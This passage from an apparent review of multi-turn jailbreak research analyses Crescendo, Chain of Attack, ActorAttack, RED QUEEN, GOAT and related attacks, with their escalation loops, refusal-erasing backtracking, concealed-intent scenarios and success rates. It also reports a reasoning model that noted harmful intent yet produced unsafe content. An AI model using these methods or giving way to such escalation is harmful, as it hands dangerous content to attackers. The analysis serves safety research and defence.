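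Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks, against seven pairings of chat service and model. The tasks ranged from weapon and drug instructions to a story with a knife fight, a profane rant and an article claiming that vaccines are unsafe. They allowed up to four attempts per task and usually backtracked after a refusal by editing the message in the chat window. By their count the attack worked in 69 of 70 cases, though in two of these a filter on Gemini's output then intervened. Because the count allows for four attempts and backtracking, it doesn't show how often a single conversation succeeds. Some of the tasks are also borderline under developers' rules. When the researchers later put 15 such tasks to Gemini Pro directly, ten times each, it carried out four of them without any attack.

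### Crescendomation, the automated version

Doing this by hand takes time and skill, so Russinovich and colleagues wrote a program called Crescendomation, which needs only ordinary API access to the target. In their experiments, GPT-4 served as both the attacker and all the judges.

1. The attacker model reads the goal, a description of Crescendo with examples, its own earlier questions, short summaries of the replies and the judges' verdicts. It writes the next message.
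2. The program adds the message to the target's conversation, and the target replies.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target declined or a content filter intervened. If so, the program deletes the message from the target's history and returns to step 1. The attacker model keeps a record of the refused message.
4. Otherwise a judge compares the reply with the goal and returns a yes or no, a percentage and a reason. A second judge reads the reason and can overturn the verdict.
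5. The verdict goes to the attacker model, and the loop continues.

The second judge is meant to catch cases where GPT-4 recognized that a reply had completed the harmful task but did not label it a success, because doing so would break its own safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues report that the second judge made these errors much rarer but introduced a few others. They also read the highest-scoring replies themselves to catch false positives.

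They allowed ten rounds and at most ten backtracks per run, with ten independent runs per goal. In the algorithm as printed, a refused message uses up a round, so the limits are ten messages per run and a hundred per goal. If refused messages don't count towards the ten rounds, the limits are twenty messages per run and two hundred per goal. A run succeeds if the judge accepts any one of its replies. Because the same judge guides the attacker and decides the score, the search also tends to find the judge's mistakes.

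On the 15 tasks in the April 2024 version, the attack succeeded at least once on every task against GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 3, and on all but one against GPT-3.5. Gemini Pro was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of at least 60% on every task and 100% on nine of them. Against LLaMA-2 70B, the attack failed every time on some tasks, including an extremist manifesto, although Russinovich and colleagues got both LLaMA-2 and its successor to write one by prompting them by hand. The 7B version of LLaMA-2 resisted about as well as the 70B version. They had not expected this, but it fits an attack written in plain language, which a model can follow without the special abilities GPT-4 needed to follow the Base64 attack.

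The judge's scores sometimes differed from those of Microsoft's content filter and from human readers' assessments. On the manifesto task, the judge gave LLaMA-2 70B's best reply 0 out of 100, but the filter gave at least one reply its highest severity score for violence. For an article calling climate change a hoax, the judge scored GPT-4's replies as high as 100, while the filter, which doesn't check for that kind of misinformation, scored them 0. Claude 3's success rate on a sexually explicit task was probably too low, since human readers found at least three more successes than the judge did.

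Crescendomation's automation mainly improves on the search done by Perez and colleagues' attacker model. It adds a fixed goal, a score after every reply, and the ability to erase refusals from the conversation.

One experiment tests how much an attack needs to adapt to its target. Russinovich and colleagues took the questions from successful attacks on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The success rate stayed at or above 90% for an article about Joe Biden's supposed cognitive decline, but fell to nearly zero for the manifesto and the explicit scene. Some of the copied questions referred to text that the new target had never written, so the test understates what a fixed script could do. The results still suggest that a script prepared in advance, like Cheng and colleagues', may work about as well as an adaptive attacker on easy tasks, and that adapting matters on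 hard ones.

### The turn-skipping test

Russinovich and colleagues propose that Crescendo works by getting the model to produce so much related text that this text overrides its safety training. They first showed the general tendency in LLaMA-2 70B, where a swear word became more likely as they added hostile sentences before it. Any language model trained on ordinary prose should behave this way.

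The Crescendo paper then analyzes a successful three-message attack. Message A asks for a short history of English profanity, B asks for a short history of one swear word, and C asks for a paragraph using that word, referring to it as "it". LLaMA-2 70B usually begins a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the paper uses the probabilities of those two words to estimate whether the model would refuse or comply.

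| Messages sent, in order | Probability of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word named | under 1% |

Without the opening question, compliance with the final request fell from 99.9% to 17.3%. Only the conversation history changed, so for this example the early turn did alter what the model did later. Xu and colleagues' crowdworker data could not isolate the effect of the history in this way.

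The last row is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The model had the same two exchanges in its history as in the row above, yet naming the word in the final message brought compliance down to less than 1%. If the accumulated text had overridden the safety training, a slightly more explicit request should have made little difference. Russinovich and colleagues present the result as showing the advantage of using the model's own output over stating the task. It could also mean that LLaMA-2's refusals depended heavily on the wording of the latest message, and that "it" did not trigger them. On that reading, the history is necessary because the pronoun has to refer to something and because B needs A to succeed, but much of the attack's success comes from avoiding the word.

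Cheng and colleagues' results complicate this second reading, because their final request was fairly explicit and still succeeded in most trials on a smaller LLaMA-2. The two experiments used different tasks, models and measures, so they don't strictly conflict, but together they make it unwise to generalise from either.

In a follow-up, Russinovich and colleagues revealed the model's last reply before message C one sentence at a time and measured the chance of compliance after each. The chance rose towards 100%, except where the reply mentioned that the word was controversial. It still rose when they removed the most influential sentence, and when they then removed the next most influential. This supports the idea that the effect builds up across the text. The model's own cautionary remarks lowered the chance of compliance, which may be useful to defenders.

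These results come from one mild example, a paragraph containing a swear word, on one model. The first word of a reply is also only a proxy for compliance, because a reply can begin with "Sure" without complying, or begin with "I" and still comply. The 99.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Crescendo works on dangerous requests.

### The comparison with other attacks

The later version of the paper compares attacks on 50 AdvBench tasks, the subset that Chao and colleagues had selected for their attack PAIR. PAIR uses an attacker model to revise a single prompt repeatedly, so it is iterative but does not escalate. Russinovich and colleagues also tested the Contextual Interaction Attack, Chain of Attack (another automated multi-turn attack, from mid-2024) and many-shot jailbreaking.

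Many-shot jailbreaking depends on context but, unlike Crescendo, needs no conversation. The attacker writes more than a hundred examples in which a user makes a harmful request and gets an answer, and places them all before the real request. In the notation this is one call, *M*(*q*\* | *H*₀), with an invented history inside *q*\*. Like Crescendo, it exploits the model's tendency to continue what it has been reading. But the target wrote none of the invented examples, and they are openly harmful, so an input filter has plenty to detect. Russinovich and colleagues had to use their own implementation of many-shot jailbreaking.

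Cheng and colleagues had reported results for GPT-4 on the same 50 tasks, which makes it possible to compare the two papers.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4, Cheng and colleagues | Average success on GPT-4, Russinovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | not tested | 56.2% |
| PAIR | 62% | 40.0% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | not tested | 37.0% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 80% | 35.6% |
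| Chain of Attack | not tested | 22.0% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 74% | not tested |

The Contextual Interaction Attack was the best method in Cheng and colleagues' paper and the second worst in Russinovich and colleagues' later one, where PAIR's success rate was also a third lower. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Cheng and colleagues counted the share of tasks for which people judged the attack successful, while Russinovich and colleagues averaged over repeated runs. The version of GPT-4 may also have changed. Still, the Contextual Interaction Attack and PAIR swapped order, and each paper's own attack performed best in that paper.

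Russinovich and colleagues also give a "binary" rate, which for Crescendo is 98%. Both figures describe the same runs. If *s*ᵢ is the number of successful runs out of ten on task *i*, then

average ASR = (1/50) Σ *s*ᵢ/10,

binary ASR = (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ ≥ 1) / 50.

Crescendo succeeded in 281 of 500 runs, with at least one success on 49 of the 50 tasks. The binary rate counts a task with one success in ten runs the same as a task with ten. It measures whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. The lower rate, 281 of 500, is the chance that a single run succeeds, and even a single run gives the attacker several scored replies.

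In the abstract, Russinovich and colleagues claim that Crescendo outperforms the other attacks on GPT-4 by 29–61%. This range can't come from the averages, where Crescendo leads by 16 to 34 points, or 41% to 155% in relative terms, so it must come from the binary rates.

Crescendo's lead is still meaningful. If each attack had ten runs per task and every task were equally hard, even Chain of Attack, at 22% per run, would succeed at least once on about 92% of tasks. Crescendo would then lead by about six points. Its actual lead was much larger, so the other attacks' successes must have been concentrated on certain tasks, with every attempt failing on the rest. Crescendo seems to have succeeded on tasks where the others never did, which is better evidence of a distinct ability than a higher average would be.

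The comparison still isn't made under equal budgets. A many-shot jailbreaking run sends the target one message, while a Crescendo run can send ten or more, with feedback from a judge after each, and can erase refusals. To separate the effect of Crescendo's method from that of its larger budget, each competing attack would need the same number of messages and the same feedback.

The April 2024 version includes none of these rivals. Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with one baseline, sending the task description directly ten times. They also ran it on 12 AdvBench tasks that GPT-4 had selected as the most severe. Crescendomation succeeded on each in at least 20% of runs, but they ran no other attack on these tasks. The original evidence therefore showed that Crescendo beats asking directly, and the comparison with other jailbreaks came only in the later version.

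### "A new class of multi-turn jailbreaks"

In April 2024 Russinovich and colleagues called Crescendo a new form of jailbreak and cited neither of the February papers. The later version of their paper uses the phrase "a new class of multi-turn jailbreaks", and its related-work section describes several multi-turn attacks. These include the Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack, along with a method that had produced a dataset of two-turn jailbreaks and another that inserts invented exchanges between user and model into the history. The section does not mention *Speak Out of Turn* by name.

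The Crescendo paper distinguishes its attack from other jailbreaks mainly on the grounds that its prompts contain no malicious text, that it relies on the model's own output, and that it needs no optimisation or access to the target's weights. These points clearly separate Crescendo from many-shot jailbreaking and suffix-optimisation attacks. They do much less to separate it from the Contextual Interaction Attack, which also starts from individually harmless questions, depends on the target's answers, and works through an ordinary API. The related-work section gives one specific difference, which is that the Contextual Interaction Attack generates all its turns in a single call to a language model.

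That difference makes Crescendo adaptive, but crowdworkers had been adapting their attacks to replies since 2020, and Perez and colleagues had already automated the process. Adaptation changes how an attacker looks for a successful conversation, and the transfer test suggests that many conversations would have worked without it.

The better candidate for something new, which the section mentions only in passing, is that a Crescendo conversation can reach the forbidden content without any message that names it. If models refuse partly by recognising explicit requests, this evades a check that the final request in Cheng and colleagues' Contextual Interaction Attack still has to pass. A developer could then fix that attack by making the model judge the last request without regard to the history, and Crescendo would still work. The evidence for this is the last row of the turn-skipping table,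 which covers one swear word on one model. The gap between 56.2% and 35.6% on GPT-4 is consistent with it, but the two attacks also differ in their number of turns, backtracking and feedback, any of which could explain the gap.

None of the three groups trained a model against one attack and then tested it on another. Russinovich and colleagues suggest using Crescendomation to generate conversations for safety training, and Zhou and colleagues recommend multi-turn training data in general, but neither group tried it. They do explain why such data had been scarce. A list of harmful requests is easy to reuse on any model, but an adaptive conversation depends on a particular model's replies, so a recorded conversation with one model is a poor test of another.

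The three papers appeared within weeks of one another and at first did not cite each other, so the groups most likely arrived at the idea independently. Their contributions also differed. Cheng and colleagues used related questions and ran the best experiment on what the answers contribute. Zhou and colleagues made the explicit claim about training data. Russinovich and colleagues left the goal unnamed, automated the attack most fully, and gave it a name that people remembered.

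## Chain of Attack, human red-teamers and actor networks, mid to late 2024

Crescendo became public in April 2024. Over the next six months, four more papers described ways of leading a model to a forbidden answer over several turns, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models mentioned gradual escalation in passing. Some of these groups knew about Crescendo and tried to improve on it, while others apparently didn't know about it and presented much the same idea as their own discovery.

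### Steering by similarity to the goal

An automated attacker needs a way to measure its progress during a conversation. Crescendomation uses GPT-4 to score each reply. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, instead used SimCSE, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, to compare each reply with the text of the forbidden request. They expected the score to rise from turn to turn in a successful attack, and it generally did in 12 example conversations they had designed by hand.

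The attack begins with a plan. An attacker model, the open chat model Vicuna 13B, drafts three series of up to five messages that run from a mild question to the goal, and the program picks the most suitable. It then sends the messages in order and tries each one twice, once in the conversation and once with an empty history. With *x* as the goal and sim as the similarity score,

*S*(*t*) = sim(*x*, *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)),

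*S*′(*t*) = sim(*x*, *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*₀)).

The two scores determine the next step.

1. **Next.** If *S*(*t*) > *S*(*t*−1) and *S*(*t*) > *S*′(*t*), the program keeps the message and moves on.
2. **Back.** If *S*(*t*) < *S*(*t*−1) but *S*′(*t*) > *S*(*t*−1), it deletes the previous turn. The message would have done better with no history at all, so the earlier turns are presumably holding it back.
3. **Regenerate.** Otherwise the attacker model rewrites the message.
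4. **End.** The program stops when a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, decides that a reply meets the goal, or after 20 iterations.

The program therefore checks at every turn whether the conversation so far is helping. This resembles the turn-skipping test in the Crescendo paper, but Yang and colleagues used the comparison only to steer the attack, and they don't report in their results section how often the history helped. That figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the program discards messages that the history didn't help. Similarity is also a poor measure of harm, because a reply that only repeated the request would score very high.

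The experiment used the 50 AdvBench requests from the PAIR paper. "Plan only" sends the drafted messages without revising them, and "plan with feedback" adds the four steps above.

| Target | PAIR | Plan only | Plan with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 42% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 4% | 28% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 86% | 32% | 94% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 82% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 28% | 68% |

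Each request counts for two percentage points, so the lead over PAIR on GPT-3.5 Turbo is four requests. The lead was larger on a second set, the 50 AdvBench requests that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most toxic. There the full attack averaged 65.6% across the five targets, compared with 49.2% for PAIR and 20.8% for the plan alone.

A planned escalation without feedback was thus much weaker than PAIR, which doesn't escalate. Most of Chain of Attack's success came from the feedback. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of adapting to the target, because the version with feedback could also delete, rewrite and retry. Yang and colleagues report that successful attacks averaged under 20 queries, about the same as PAIR, but they counted calls to the attacker model, and the algorithm as printed sends the target two messages per iteration.

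They also replayed successful conversations on other models. Conversations that had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo also worked on GPT-4 in 41.5% of cases for the first set of requests and 31.0% for the second, but on Llama 2 in only 5.9% and 10.3%. The Crescendo transfer test also had mixed results.

Most successes took about three turns, and with more aggressive requests the attack tended to become a single-turn jailbreak. In Yang and colleagues' example plan, the last messages openly ask for the forbidden instructions and give an invented reason for wanting them. Chain of Attack therefore lacks Crescendo's most distinctive feature, a final message that never names the goal. It has the same structure as the Contextual Interaction Attack, with an added correction loop, so it is a better way to search for a weakness that Cheng and colleagues had already described.

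### People in many turns against programs in one

In August 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that labels data and tests models for AI developers, studied how well skilled people could jailbreak models over several turns. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used at least six experienced red-teamers against each defence. The vast majority had tested three or more leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university.

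The human red-teamers worked through a chat interface and could not access the model's weights or write its replies. But several of their comments mention "forking" a conversation to return to an earlier point after a refusal.

The red-teamers tried to elicit answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests that comes with instructions for a judge. One red-teamer had 30 minutes per request. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second red-teamer started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. GPT-4o then checked every success the reviewers had approved.

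All four targets were versions of Llama 3 8B with an added defence. RR and CYGNET are related defences that disrupt the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs those states during training so that the model learns to behave safely anyway. DERTA teaches the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks on RR, LAT and DERTA, and took the results for CYGNET from its developers' paper.

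| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one automated attack succeeded | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (quoted) | 0% (quoted) | 70.4% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report that human red-teamers had success rates above 70% against defences whose developers had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. That describes LAT and CYGNET well. Against RR, however, the red-teamers reached only 51.7%. Regardless of what DERTA's developers had reported, at least one automated attack succeeded against it on 68.3% of the requests in this experiment.

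The automated attackers had one turn and the human attackers had many, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of attacker from the effect of the number of turns. That would require also testing people limited to a single message and a program that can hold a conversation, and Li and colleagues tested neither. They describe their set-up as closely related to Crescendo's but left Crescendo out because Microsoft had not yet released its code.

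Li and colleagues report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but this doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary, because a red-teamer who is free to use ten messages has no reason to work out whether one would have been enough. They suggest limiting people to one turn or condensing their conversations into single messages, and other researchers later did the second.

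Other differences are smaller. People had a time limit while programs had a limited number of steps, and people could also choose among three temperature settings. Human successes were checked more strictly, since two people and GPT-4o all had to agree on each one, so the human rates are probably a little low. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

The 70% success rate for human red-teamers covers all their multi-turn tactics, not just escalation. They labelled each success with one main tactic from a list of seven that Scale AI had developed over dozens of commercial projects. Only one of the seven, "Hidden Intention Streamline", is escalation in the sense used here, a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation. Li and colleagues compare it to Crescendo. This tactic worked against all four defences, but so did asking directly and disguising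 the text of the request. The paper's main example conversation relies on disguised text.

One result suggests that human skill or persistence mattered apart from any gap in refusal training. The red-teamers also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model rather than teach it to refuse. They got correct answers to 43 biosecurity questions 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. A lack of conversations in refusal training would not alone lead us to expect this. However, the red-teamers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours on the task in total.

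The paper's lasting contribution was its dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 user messages in 537 successful conversations, or about 5.4 per conversation. The percentages in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone, so the public dataset omits at least a fifth of the successful conversations. With legal advice, the researchers removed many conversations about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons or hazards, so the dataset underrepresents the most dangerous subjects. They also removed all of the models' replies. Anyone who replays the messages has to use a new model's replies, and messages that refer to the original replies may then make no sense.

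Li and colleagues claim to have exposed a gap in how developers test defences, and the evidence supports this well. CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against human red-teamers, although differences in set-up make that reversal less certain. Li and colleagues didn't claim to have discovered escalation, and their list of tactics suggests that professional red-teamers were already using it.

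### Starting from a related person or thing

In *Derail Yourself* (October 2024), Ren, Li and colleagues tried to fix what they saw as a flaw in Crescendo. Crescendomation gives its attacker model a few hand-written examples, and they argued that its conversations tend to resemble those examples and may fail on unfamiliar goals. Their attack, ActorAttack, instead prompts the attacker model to find starting points in what it already knows.

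Given a goal, the attacker model lists people and things connected with it. They call these "actors", and an actor can be a historical figure, a book, a news outlet or a social movement. For each actor, the attacker model writes an outline of how a conversation could move from that actor to the goal, and then drafts up to five messages that follow the outline. It does this before contacting the target, by playing both parts:

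*q*ₜ ~ *p*(· | *x*, *c*, *z*, *Ĥ*ₜ₋₁),

where *c* is the actor and its connection to the goal, *z* is the outline, and *Ĥ* is an imagined conversation in which the attacker model has guessed the target's replies. Ren and colleagues call this "self-talk". They reason that models trained on similar data will answer the same question in similar ways, so the guesses should be close enough.

When the real conversation starts, a GPT-4-based judge evaluates each reply. If the target lacks information about the subject, the program drops that actor and picks another. If the target refuses, the program deletes the message and sends a milder one. By default the attack tries three actors, so it can send up to fifteen messages, not counting rewrites. A GPT-4o judge scores the outcome from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

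| Target | Best single-turn rival (CodeAttack) | ActorAttack, messages fixed in advance | ActorAttack with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 75.0% | 85.5% |

Adaptation raised the average from 70.5% to 78.8%. It made a far larger difference in Chain of Attack, where the plan alone averaged 28% on the PAIR requests and the full attack averaged 75%. The goals, judges and targets differ, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable. But the pattern, like Cheng and colleagues' earlier results with two prepared questions on Llama 2, suggests that a well-written script needs little adjustment, in which case adaptation mainly repairs poor scripts.

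Ren and colleagues compared their attack, ActorAttack, with Crescendo on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at several query budgets, a comparison few researchers made that year. ActorAttack succeeded more often at every budget, and its messages varied more between attempts. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 78% of goals and Crescendo on 24%. That test limited conversations to five turns, which is ActorAttack's normal length but half of the ten rounds that Russinovich and colleagues gave Crescendomation. The limit hurts Crescendo more because it escalates slowly, while ActorAttack starts with a five-message plan.

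ActorAttack also worked on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, for 60% of goals. In the examples that Ren and colleagues print, the model's reasoning identified the harmful intent and noted that it should follow its safety policies, but the model still gave unsafe content. This fits competing objectives much better than mismatched generalization, the other failure mode Wei and colleagues describe, in which the model would fail to recognise the harm. Ren and colleagues also suggest a conflict between helpfulness and safety. The printed examples are too few to show how common this behaviour was among the successful attacks.

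The paper also introduced SafeMTData, a safety training dataset. Ren and colleagues collected 1,000 successful ActorAttack conversations with another model and placed a refusal at the first harmful reply instead of at the end, since an earlier answer can already help someone with bad intentions. Training Llama 3 8B on this data also lowered Crescendo's success rate, which is relevant to whether the two attacks exploit the same weakness.

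#### How much work the theory does

Ren and colleagues say that actor-network theory inspired ActorAttack. This sociological approach is associated with Bruno Latour, whose *Science in Action* (1987) they cite. It explains events by tracing relations among people, objects and institutions, and it counts non-human things as actors. ActorAttack borrows the inclusion of non-human actors and a set of six actor types, sorted by how each influences the goal. One type, for example, covers those who distribute harmful material.

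The paper formally describes its actor network as a tree, with the goal at the root, the six types below it and specific names below those, which makes it closer to a list with six headings than to a network. No actor is connected to any other, and each conversation uses only one. Actor-network theory is about how actors influence each other, but nothing in the algorithm depends on that influence. The same program could run on any reasonable checklist for brainstorming related names.

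The six types might still help as a checklist, but Ren and colleagues didn't report comparing them with a plain request for related people and things. They did show that success rises with the number of actors. *SoK* (August 2026), a systematization of multi-turn jailbreaks that tested the attack's components, found that this gain levels off. It concluded that extra starting points mainly raise the chance of finding a path that works. Removing the step-by-step outline cut success substantially on every target. The outline doesn't come from Latour, so his theory seems to have inspired the less important half of the method.

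The actors also make the attack harder for a message filter to catch, because a conversation about a historical person or a book gives every message an innocent subject. Llama Guard 2 rated ActorAttack's messages as less likely to be unsafe than Crescendo's. Crescendo conversations also avoid naming the goal, but ActorAttack improves the search for attacks by automating the choice of an innocent subject.

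*LLMs Know Their Vulnerabilities*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, is a later version of *Derail Yourself*. Ren and colleagues renamed the attack from ActorAttack to ActorBreaker but kept essentially the same method, so a list that includes both names counts one attack twice. The new subtitle refers to "natural distribution shifts", meaning that the attack's ordinary-looking messages differ from the openly harmful requests in safety training. This idea is close to mismatched generalization.

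### Concealment in a prepared conversation

In September 2024, a month before ActorAttack, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) published *RED QUEEN*. They suspected that safety training teaches models to recognise a user's intent more than the subject of a request. In a quick test, they asked GPT-4o two questions about each of 100 harmful actions. It refused every question about how to carry out the action and answered 96% of the questions about what the action was.

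Their attack therefore gives the user a respectable motive. The user claims to be worried about a crime that someone else is planning, asks how to prevent it, and then moves through questions about evidence to a request for the forbidden plan. Jiang and colleagues wrote scenarios for five occupations and five personal relationships, each in versions of one, three, four and five turns. They combined the resulting 40 scenarios with 1,400 harmful actions to get 56,000 test items. They describe all 56,000 as multi-turn, but the total of 40 is only correct if it includes the ten single-turn versions, which would make a quarter of the items single-turn.

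RED QUEEN fixes the conversation in advance, including the assistant's side. Llama 3 70B drafted the earlier replies and people edited them, so the target model produces only the last answer. In this respect RED QUEEN is closer to many-shot jailbreaking than to Crescendo. The fixed conversation also allows a fairly clean comparison between the effect of multiple turns and the effect of content. The table gives success rates for some of the ten targets, with one reply per item.

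| Target | Direct request | Empty exchanges, then the request | Scenario in one message | Scenario over three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 0.9% | 64.7% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6% | 1.5% | 49.1% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9% | 1.1% | 20.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4% | 8.2% | 23.8% | 52.8% |
| Average of all ten | 4.3% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 39.8% |

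Extra turns without relevant content barely changed the success rate, which matches Cheng and colleagues' result for unrelated questions. The false motive accounted for most of the attack's success, even in a single message. Spreading it over three turns raised success on seven of the ten targets and lowered it on the other three. The three-turn version also includes the assistant's replies, while the single-message version contains only the user's lines. The gain on GPT-4o and the large Llama models may therefore come from that extra text rather than from the turns, as Cheng and colleagues' flattening test suggested for Llama 2.

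Larger models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalization, because a larger model can follow an elaborate story and has the knowledge to write a detailed plan. Some smaller models failed to understand the scenario and produced plans that made no sense, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had trouble with Base64.

The 87.6% in the abstract is the three-turn result for GPT-4o, whose average across the multi-turn versions was 82.1%. Both figures depend on a judge that Jiang and colleagues designed for the purpose. On 100 replies, four existing judges agreed with human labels between 33% and 71% of the time, and the replies' warnings that the plan was fictional seemed to cause errors. The new judge agreed 96% of the time. It looks for "suspicious hints" as well as detailed plans, so a reply can count as a success without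 containing a usable plan.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 models on about 11,200 of these conversations, paired with safe answers. On the 70B model, the attack's success rate fell from 37.9% to 1.3%, with no loss on two general benchmarks. They kept the training and test items separate, but both came from the same 40 scenarios with different harmful actions inserted. The result shows that a model can learn to recognise these scripts, but it is little evidence of whether the model would resist a different scenario.

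### Who noticed it, and when

Each of these papers presented something as new, and they differ widely in which earlier multi-turn attacks they discuss.

| Paper | What it presents as new | Earlier multi-turn work it discusses |
|---|---|---|
| *Chain of Attack* (May) | An attack that adapts to the conversation, and a "covert attack mode" in dialogue | Two papers from 2023 |
| Li and colleagues (August) | Evidence that defences fail against people in many turns, and a dataset | Crescendo and some work from the same summer |
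| *RED QUEEN* (September) | The first multi-turn scenarios that conceal intent | CoSafe, a 2024 attack that puts the harmful request in the last message |
| *Derail Yourself* (October) | Automatic discovery of varied starting points | Crescendo, Chain of Attack, attacks that split up a request, and Li and colleagues |

None of the four discusses the Contextual Interaction Attack. The omission is most surprising in *Derail Yourself*, whose planned questions closely resemble the method Cheng and colleagues had published eight months earlier.

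Yang and colleagues probably didn't know about the early 2024 papers when they did their work. The latest works they cite date from December 2023, and one entry has an access date of 5 December 2023. They may have had the idea at about the same time as Cheng and colleagues and released it later. It is less clear whether *RED QUEEN* was developed independently, since Crescendo was already five months old and had attracted attention. *RED QUEEN* says in its related-work section that most earlier attacks use one turn and state their harmful intent explicitly, which was still true, though there were exceptions by then.

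Meta's July 2024 technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, also lists "gradually escalating violation" among the techniques its red-teamers used. The user starts with a more or less harmless request, then keeps asking for more exaggerated content until the model produces something that seriously breaks the rules. Multi-turn conversations largely led to more harmful outputs, according to the report. It describes the red-teamers' techniques as a mix of well known, published and unpublished ones, and doesn't present escalation as a discovery. A year earlier, *Llama 2* (2023) had stated that Meta's red-teaming included non-English prompts and dialogue contexts because these were a "well-known attack vector". The phrase may refer to something other than escalation, but it suggests that experienced testers already saw conversation history as an obvious place to look for weaknesses before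 any of the named attacks existed.

Jiang and colleagues originally called *RED QUEEN* "the first work constructing multi-turn scenarios to conceal attackers' harmful intent." That claim is too broad, because the earlier Crescendo and Contextual Interaction Attack both hide a harmful goal behind harmless questions. The conclusion of a later version limits the claim to scenarios in which the user says they are preventing someone else's crime, which is much easier to defend. But the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) still describes Red Queen as the first jailbreak to hide malicious intent in a multi-round conversation.

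## Automated multi-turn red-teaming, late 2024 to 2026

By October 2024, Crescendomation, Chain of Attack and ActorAttack had replaced the human attacker with a program. The systems that followed kept the same basic loop, and each changed one part of it: what information the attacker model has, how many conversations it runs at once, how many models share the work, or how the attacker model learns. Success rates above 90% became common, so a high rate no longer distinguished one system from another.

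### Prompted attackers

Meta's GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, imitates people who try one publicly known technique after another in the same conversation. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker model descriptions of seven such techniques, taken from human testing and published research. Some dictate the form of the reply, some surround the forbidden request with acceptable ones, and some place it in a fictional setting. Before each message, the attacker model writes down its observations on the last reply, the conversation's progress, and the technique it will use next. No separate judge runs during the conversation. The attacker is a "helpful-only" model, trained to help whether or not a request is safe, with no special training in red-teaming.

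Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a benchmark that draws partly on AdvBench and HarmBench. Each conversation had at most five turns, and a request counted as a success if Llama 3 70B judged any reply unsafe in any of ten conversations. GOAT succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. They also rebuilt Crescendo with the same attacker model, judge and five-turn limit, and GOAT succeeded more often on every target.

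That comparison is tighter than most of the earlier ones, but the five-turn limit handicaps Crescendo, as it did in Ren and colleagues' test. Pavlova and colleagues found that Crescendo needed more turns than GOAT to reach its best success rate. GOAT can use a strong technique in its first message, and in its successful conversations with Llama 3.1 it usually opened with a hypothetical scenario. GOAT is a multi-turn attack, but escalation is only one of the tactics it may use.

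Pavlova and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no other automated method could switch between techniques like this in a long conversation. The claim is plausible if it means choosing from a list of techniques, since Perez and colleagues' attacker model and Crescendomation both adapted to replies but had no such list. The techniques were already public, and one comes from Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken*. Pavlova and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their method introduces no risks beyond those of existing attacks.

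A few months later, *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changed how the attack responds to a refusal. An assistant model drafts a series of requests that escalate from mild ones to the forbidden goal, and a program sends them in order. When the target refuses a request, the program deletes it, as Crescendomation does, and checks whether the target's previous answer did what the previous message asked. If it did, the program inserts a request of intermediate harmfulness. If it didn't, the program asks the target to revise that answer. Citing Freedman and Fraser's experiments, Weng and colleagues argue that a model that has given a mildly harmful answer is more likely to give a more harmful one, which they call "self-corruption".

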